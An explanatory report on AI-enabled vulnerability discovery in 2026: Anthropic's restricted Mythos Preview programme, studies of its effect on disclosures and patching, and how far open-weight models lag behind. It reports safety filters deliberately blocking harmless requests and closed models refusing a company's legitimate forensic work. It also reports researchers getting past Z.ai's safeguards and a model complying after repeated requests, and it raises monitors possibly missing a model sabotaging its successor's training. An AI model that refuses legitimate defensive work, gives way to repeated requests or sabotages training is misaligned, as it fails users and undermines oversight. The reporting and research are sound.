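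The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. He argues that as progress speeds up, a model held back for the same number of months will be further ahead of the public ones. The delay may also lengthen. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, and train the model for everyday tasks that its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

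OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. But slower releases would widen the gap unless development slowed too. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Patel would close the gap by requiring a company to have a new model in public use for at least 90 days before using it to help develop a stronger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier proposed a waiting period before such use, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. Patel argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is even less fit to build its successor, because monitoring that cannot catch it helping someone with a bioweapon will not catch it sabotaging the next model's training either.

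The rule would apply to each company separately and would guarantee the public at least three months with each model before its developer could use it to help build the next one. That is far less than the two years arXiv needed after its surge began. Patel accepts that developers should finish their safeguards before releasing a model. A model that nobody could make safe would therefore stay private, and under the rule its developer could not use it to build a stronger one.

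## Early access for defenders to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that it considered too dangerous to offer to the public, and it lent the model to selected defenders instead of keeping it to itself. Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities in software, and work out how an attacker would exploit them, with very little human help. Anthropic had not trained it for this purpose. The ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, as Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

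Anthropic reported in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and feared that some of them would not restrict who used them. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders fix as many flaws as possible before that happened.

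Early access to Claude Mythos Preview is the most direct test so far of whether a head start helps defenders, because some firms had the model and others did not, and disclosed software flaws normally appear in a public register with a date.

Mythos Preview had a large lead over other models, though firms without it still had useful tools. Mosk cites tests by the British AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, one of the two strongest Chinese models, scored 21.4.

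### Who got the model

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so Mosk dates their head start from March.

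On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising such organisations is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible through a few repairs, but it means that a town hospital or a small software company gets access last.

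### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Finding a software flaw protects people only once they are running a repaired version. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its public record of the results shows where delays occur after a flaw is found.

According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, its models had found 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November. Six outside security firms check them, reproducing each problem, judging how serious it is, and writing a report for the people who maintain the code. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

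Maintainers then have to decide whether the report describes a real security problem, write a fix, test it and release it. By convention, whoever found the flaw keeps the details private for 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after its release so that users have time to install it.

Neither Anthropic nor Mosk can count how many users install the patches. Many users update slowly, and publishing a flaw or its repair shows attackers where to look, so a patch can make some users less safe until they install it.

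A company that scans its own code has fewer steps between finding a flaw and fixing it. Its security team can hand the flaw to colleagues whose job is to fix it, and the company decides when to ship the repair.

### What changed at the firms with access

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, measured how access affected the large companies. He collected 177,104 flaws made public between January 2024 and October 2026, almost all from the international register of vulnerabilities, and matched them to the firms whose products they affected. His treated group was the twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the comparison firms could gain access by joining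 Project Glasswing later.

Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose firms with access publish twice as many flaws after the launch as before it, while firms without access publish 10% more. The 10% is an estimate of how much the first group would have grown without access, and the rest of its growth is the estimated effect of access. This is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without access. Mosk compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it, and allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given month. He found that the groups did not diverge significantly before the partners got the model. He also found no effect when he repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

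Access raised disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month above an earlier average of 29. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 13 firms with access, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to about 240%. Disclosures of the more damaging flaws rose two and a half times. Disclosures also rose for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the model found more than the easiest cases.

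The timing suggests that the firms were reporting new flaws rather than clearing out old reports. The median gap between reserving a flaw's entry in the register and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that the average firm credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. Mosk considers this the most direct evidence that the model produced new knowledge inside the firms.

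#### Repair speed

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. He looked at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. Firms with access fixed these flaws about as quickly as before, relative to other firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, who had no access to the model, still passed on the firms' fixes in a median of one day.

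These measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and disclosed yet, and there may be many. Anthropic wrote in its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most were still secret. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, and a company may repair its own online services without publishing anything. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the large firms also had a backlog of flaws they had yet to fix or disclose.

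#### Outside researchers

Software makers often pay independent researchers for reporting flaws. These researchers could not use Mythos Preview but had to compete with company teams that could. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

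If that pattern is real, some of the benefit spread to companies outside the project, because skilled people moved to code that the model had not reached. But the drop is small, at about one flaw every two years for the researchers who had concentrated on the partners' code, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

#### Attacks

Relative to Chinese firms, the share of the partners' newly published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Most of that fall came from the partners publishing more flaws, rather than from attackers exploiting fewer. If attackers exploit five of a company's 100 published flaws, and the company then publishes another 100 that nobody is attacking, the share halves while the number of exploited flaws stays at five.

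Mosk therefore also counted the exploited flaws and compared the partners with other large non-Chinese firms. The partners together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. He found no evidence that publishing so many more flaws had helped attackers, which had been a reasonable fear. He also found no fall in zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public first hears of them. Their number should eventually fall if defenders are finding flaws before attackers do.

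It may be too early to see an effect. Attackers had probably developed most of the mid-2026 zero-days before April. The partners also have only about four a month, so even a large percentage drop would be hard to detect. Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. They cover only flaws published by the end of May, so they are little evidence about attacks in autumn 2026.

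### How far to trust the comparison

Chinese firms are hard to compare with American ones. Most are much smaller, and five of them account for about two thirds of the Chinese firms' flaws, with two router makers well ahead of the rest. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad. If the authorities had tightened control after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, and access to Mythos Preview would have looked more useful than it was.

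Mosk looked for signs of this and found the reverse. Public disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and more independent researchers received credit for them. He cannot rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached any public database. When he limited the analysis to the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the estimated effect fell from 120% to about 90%. Adding nine Russian firms changed nothing, but this is a very weak check because those firms contributed only ten flaws in total.

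A more serious difficulty is that Chinese firms lacked access to all Anthropic models, including those on general sale. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and the partners could use it like any other customer. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, with a further 57% or so associated with the period since Opus 4.6 came out. Some of the headline effect may therefore come from the public release of Opus 4.6, although an alternative method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws left the Mythos effect almost unchanged.

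Comparing the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, avoids both problems. This gives an estimate of only about 40%, which is significant by one of Mosk's tests and marginal by another. However, it covers just the first two months, when the gap with Chinese firms was also much smaller than it later became. Mosk also treats the 26 firms as outsiders until June, but Anthropic reported on 22 May that one of them, Cloudflare, had already found 2,000 bugs with the model. Others may have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that got access in April. Any early access among the 26 firms would make the effect look smaller than it was.

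About 42% of the raw increase in the partners' disclosures came from reports by people outside the affected firm. About a third came from the firms' own teams, and the source of the rest is unknown. Some of the outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another partner, but most of the growth came from researchers who had not been credited in 2024. Publicly available AI tools were probably also helping people find flaws at the time.

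The estimates make it likely that access helped these firms find and disclose between 40% and 120% more flaws. It is harder to tell whether delaying general release helped, because Mosk compares firms that had the model with firms that did not. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, Microsoft and Google would still have had it, but so would attackers. The case for restricting it depends on the attacks that would have followed, which no comparison between firms can measure.

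### The backlog in open-source software

Open-source projects show what happens when the people who have to make the repairs have little spare time. These are Anthropic's totals for flaws of every severity:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

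Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or just under 100 a month. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. But the total number of reports grew by about 650 a month, and the backlog tripled.

The calculation treats all flaws alike, but maintainers deal with the worst first. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, or 14%, more than twice the overall rate. Volunteers can also move quickly. On 15 September, an Anthropic employee reported a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that was one of its worst in years. Curl's volunteer maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, brought their next release forward by two weeks, and shipped the fix on 14 October.

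In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90-day window. Some had probably fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had missed those fixes. Anthropic also acknowledged the real problem that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

The first reason no longer applies, because by 20 August, 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches recorded in November had gone to those first 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have been open, leaving aside any duplicates. Unannounced repairs may account for some of that 60%. Overwork probably explains much of it, since several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow its disclosures so they could design patches.

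The curl team, led by Daniel Stenberg, refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover from the flood of them. From 26 October, it also required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg, who wrote the post *curl on OSS-Scanner*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but he sees no way to avoid that. The team clearly adapted to AI, but it gave up some protection to do so.

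Early access to Mythos Preview was only part of curl's problem. Stenberg writes that the project received hundreds of reports within a few months, all produced with some use of AI. Most people sending reports to open-source projects were never Glasswing partners, so holding back one model could not have saved the maintainers much work.

### Why paid teams did better

Anthropic's figures suggest that staff and control over the code mattered more than having the strongest model. In May it reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic explained that companies were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

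An open-source project with paid engineers can also act quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The Linux Foundation was also a launch partner, but its disclosures show no lasting rise in Mosk's data. They averaged about 9 a month before the launch, 13 in April and May, and 9.5 from June to September. Over the same periods, Microsoft's monthly average rose from about 100 to 178 and then to 592.

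The contrast is probably real, but the two sets of figures make it look sharper than it is. Anthropic publishes how many flaws it has reported to open-source projects, so anyone can see how many remain unpatched, but the companies publish no such total for their own code. Mosk sees a company's flaw only when somebody discloses it, usually together with a patch, so Microsoft might have thousands of unpatched flaws that don't appear in any statistics.

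### Disputes over Anthropic's numbers

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was an early critic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Anthropic keeps flaws secret on the grounds that publishing them before users have the repair would endanger those users. As a partial substitute, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it was not altered. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real or serious.

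Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The test scores favour Anthropic, but ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. Evidence from curl gives Schneier some support. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the model had found only one. A community effort followed, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that it led to repairs for 18 vulnerabilities in a single release. Curl is only one program, and a heavily examined one, and none of the 18 was rated above medium severity, but people without privileged access could evidently find many vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had missed.

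#### False alarms and inflated ratings

Anthropic reports that the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes duplicates of known bugs, as well as problems that maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because no attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

Maintainers can be much stricter. In November, after curl joined Anthropic's free scanning service, it received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, found that three were not bugs, and rejected one because the proposed change would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He adds that curl had recently raised its own threshold, which partly explains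 the low acceptance rate. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and the other as medium.

Claude's severity ratings had looked more inflated earlier in the year. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the subject, but Anthropic's May figures also suggest inflation. Of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. The headline figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws at partner firms may be similarly inflated, since no outsider has been able to check it.

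#### Records that do not match

Garrity also found that Anthropic's public records did not match. In late August, its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made him doubt the high confirmation rate. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Anthropic's published definitions explain some of this. A ledger entry omits the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so the public lists of advisories are bound to be shorter than the totals. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description and issues a new fingerprint. But on 2 November it reduced three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers,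 after discovering many duplicates among its own findings. Garrity had reason to distrust the counts, and any calculation that uses them, including the four-year backlog, is approximate.

### The June release and those left out

Anthropic wrote in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public. On 2 June it said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release a similar model, but it released one a week later. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

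Anthropic said it had spent months improving the safeguards and had deliberately set them to block some harmless requests. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, although the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. The public got access for most kinds of work about nine weeks after the April announcement, but security work remained restricted. A small company that asked Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in its own code got the weaker model's answer, as an attacker would.

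On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both new models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had acted on a narrow technique for bypassing the safeguards, which exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Amazon researchers had discovered the technique. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked it in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

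Partners could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview in the meantime, since the order covered only the two new models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that a group of American organisations regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. A foreign hospital or power company in the project therefore depended on decisions by the US government as well as by Anthropic.

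Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them at that point, according to the Reuters report in South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened a larger programme in which qualifying security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic had forecast on 2 June that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the larger programme opened about two months before the earliest date in that forecast, December 2026.

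Outsiders still benefit when a partner repairs software that they use. A hospital running Windows gains from Microsoft's patches if it installs them, even if it is not part of Project Glasswing. It gains much less if its most vulnerable software comes from a small supplier, or if its network runs on Chinese equipment. Anthropic barred companies controlled from China and Russia before Mythos Preview, and Mosk compares the ban's effect to an export control imposed by a private firm. The ban may slow Chinese efforts to use the model for attacks, but people in other countries who use Chinese routers, cameras and phones also miss the repairs that the model might have made possible.

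## Open-weight models and the length of the head start

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview, but how long those users stayed ahead of attackers depended on when another developer published a similar model for anyone to download. Adaptation windows usually end with an open release like this. Open release is also the alternative to staged deployment, because publishing the weights on the first day gives attackers and defenders the same tool at once. Supporters of open models argue that this helps society adapt faster.

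### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure how far open models lag closed ones by testing an open model, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared. Estimates therefore disagree partly because researchers measure at different times.

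In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks involving skills such as cryptography and taking apart compiled programs. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

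AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. The main exercise had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI's published range of four to seven months therefore covers two different abilities, with open models closer to the frontier on single tasks than on long attacks.

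AISI gives less weight to the network result because it had few such networks, and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not optimize its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in similar tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

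In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap had not necessarily widened since July, because Epoch used its own index and tested a newer model, GLM-5.3. The frontier had also jumped in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and around a jump that large, a small difference in an open model's capability can change the estimated gap by many months.

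It is unclear whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 in hacking but only one from December 2025 overall. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of four months in May 2026, well below Epoch's figure for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

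| Estimate | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task completed | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
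| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Trends over several years are even harder to establish. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging all past models by one set of tests, since every test reflects the period when it was made.

Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This limitation matters a great deal for restricted models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5 to the public, so a count that starts with the public release leaves out nine weeks in which defenders were already at work.

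### When Mythos-level hacking became public

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August, the release date given in both KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). If GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview, the adaptation window lasted 143 days.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, writing that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if people think open models are dangerous, but it was also admitting that its partners' head start was over.

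Test scores mostly support the comparison for one skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 that Mosk gives for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's scores may be slightly high, since it reported 24.4 for the older GLM-5.2 and Mosk gives 21.4.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months also suggests a gap, because counting back that far from the release of the weights gives February, when Mythos Preview was not yet public.

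The head start on long attacks may therefore have lasted until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 4 November, 211 days after Anthropic's announcement. Kimi's general score exceeded that of Fable 5, the public successor to Mythos Preview, but a general score is weak evidence of hacking ability. A reasonable estimate for the whole head start is five to seven months.

Some security writers thought the head start had, for practical purposes, ended much sooner. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* made that argument in June, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most criminal operations don't depend on a single difficult task. An ordinary gang may gain more from a private assistant that helps with every stage of a break-in than from one that writes brilliant exploits. By that standard, the threshold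 that matters is lower, and attackers passed it about ten weeks after the April announcement.

Even by the later date, the head start ended sooner than Anthropic had planned for. In June it had forecast that rivals would need 6 to 12 months to catch up, but Z.ai published a similar model within three. Anthropic opened its larger access programme for security teams on 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3 became publicly available to download. Small teams that had to wait for that programme benefited from other people's patches but got no head start of their own.

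The restriction also did not create all of the 143 days. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Z.ai would still have needed time to build an equivalent. The restriction may have made that harder, because developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, but cannot easily do so without access to the stronger model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Nobody has measured how many days restricting access adds.

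### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai's delay was a small staged deployment. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that by 27 August it had also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenAI also released smaller versions of GPT-2 before the full model, but over nine months.

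The safeguards included systems to screen requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Z.ai's licence requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual turnover and want to offer the model as a service, and criminals can ignore the licence.

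Two weeks was also far less than the 90 days that software makers usually get to fix flaws. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high severity. Z.ai's partners may have learned something useful in 14 days, but most people who maintain or use software could do little.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks rose soon afterwards. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

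Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com (November 2026) in *Double Trouble*. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show which model was used, and a report may arrive some time after the break-in.

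The most alarming discovery was a pair of critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

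The Next Web (October 2026) reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Open-weight models had no known role in finding them. Once the flaws were known, an attacker could have used an open-weight model to exploit them, but there is no public evidence of how often anyone did.

The British report gives the strongest link to open models, because the agency named them as one of the attackers' tools. But the agency also named resold access to closed models, and did not give the share of attacks that used each. The timing fits GLM-5.3, whose weights came out days before September, but it also fits a slower spread of GLM-5.2, or criminals getting better at using what they already had. Researchers cited by Axios say open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government before the GLM-5.3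 weights were public.

Public evidence supports the claims that attacks have risen and that some involved open models, but it isn't enough to estimate how many attacks would have failed without those models. Better records might not settle the question, because someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no account or log with its developer. Investigators may find the damage without learning which model helped cause it.

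### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

A few weeks before the worst of the news, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected that security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. He cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had matched Mythos Preview and whose weights had been public for over a month without much visible harm.

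In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) is less confident after a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people had begun to call "Black October". He largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it", and he adds that he is no expert on cybersecurity. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

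Lambert's forecast about harm has held up fairly well so far. His claim about April is much harder to support, because GLM-5.3 was not released in April. By 28 August, the largest software companies had spent almost five months repairing their products with Mythos Preview. If those repairs are part of the reason the autumn was not worse, the mild outcome is evidence that the head start helped. If they made little difference, Lambert is right that an earlier release would have done little extra harm. The autumn's attacks don't show which explanation is correct, because defenders everywhere benefited somewhat from the repairs.

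### Defending with an open model

Open release can speed up adaptation because people can defend themselves without waiting for a developer's approval. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model when it investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models. Safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, Axios reports.

An investigator has to study the intruder's commands and code, and an automatic filter may be unable to tell this from preparing an attack. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, but it was available and answered the investigator's requests. The case shows that restricting a model can slow down a victim's investigation, but it is one company's account of one incident and cannot show how often closed models obstruct defenders.

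AISI recognises other benefits of open weights. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, which matters when the data describe an unrepaired flaw. It can also adapt the model to its own systems, and no supplier can change or withdraw it, a protection that users of Fable 5 lacked during the shutdown in June. Open weights also allow safety research that nobody can do through a developer's interface.

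Open-weight models are often cheaper too. At the developers' advertised rates, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower prices, both a town hospital checking its systems and a criminal attacking them could afford many more runs.

Z.ai based part of its case on fairness, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, as Baptista and Chen report. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The fairness argument had some merit, since Anthropic's restricted programme had reached only about 200 organisations by June. But open-source maintainers already had thousands of flaws to repair, and further scanning helps them only if it comes with repairs they can use.

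Many organisations also struggle to use a model they are free to download. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, developers got open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the obstacle they named most often was the cost of computing. Renting the model from a hosting company avoids buying hardware but gives up some privacy. The hardware barrier may fall quickly, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the frontier within a year.

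### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban an attacker or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options for good. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

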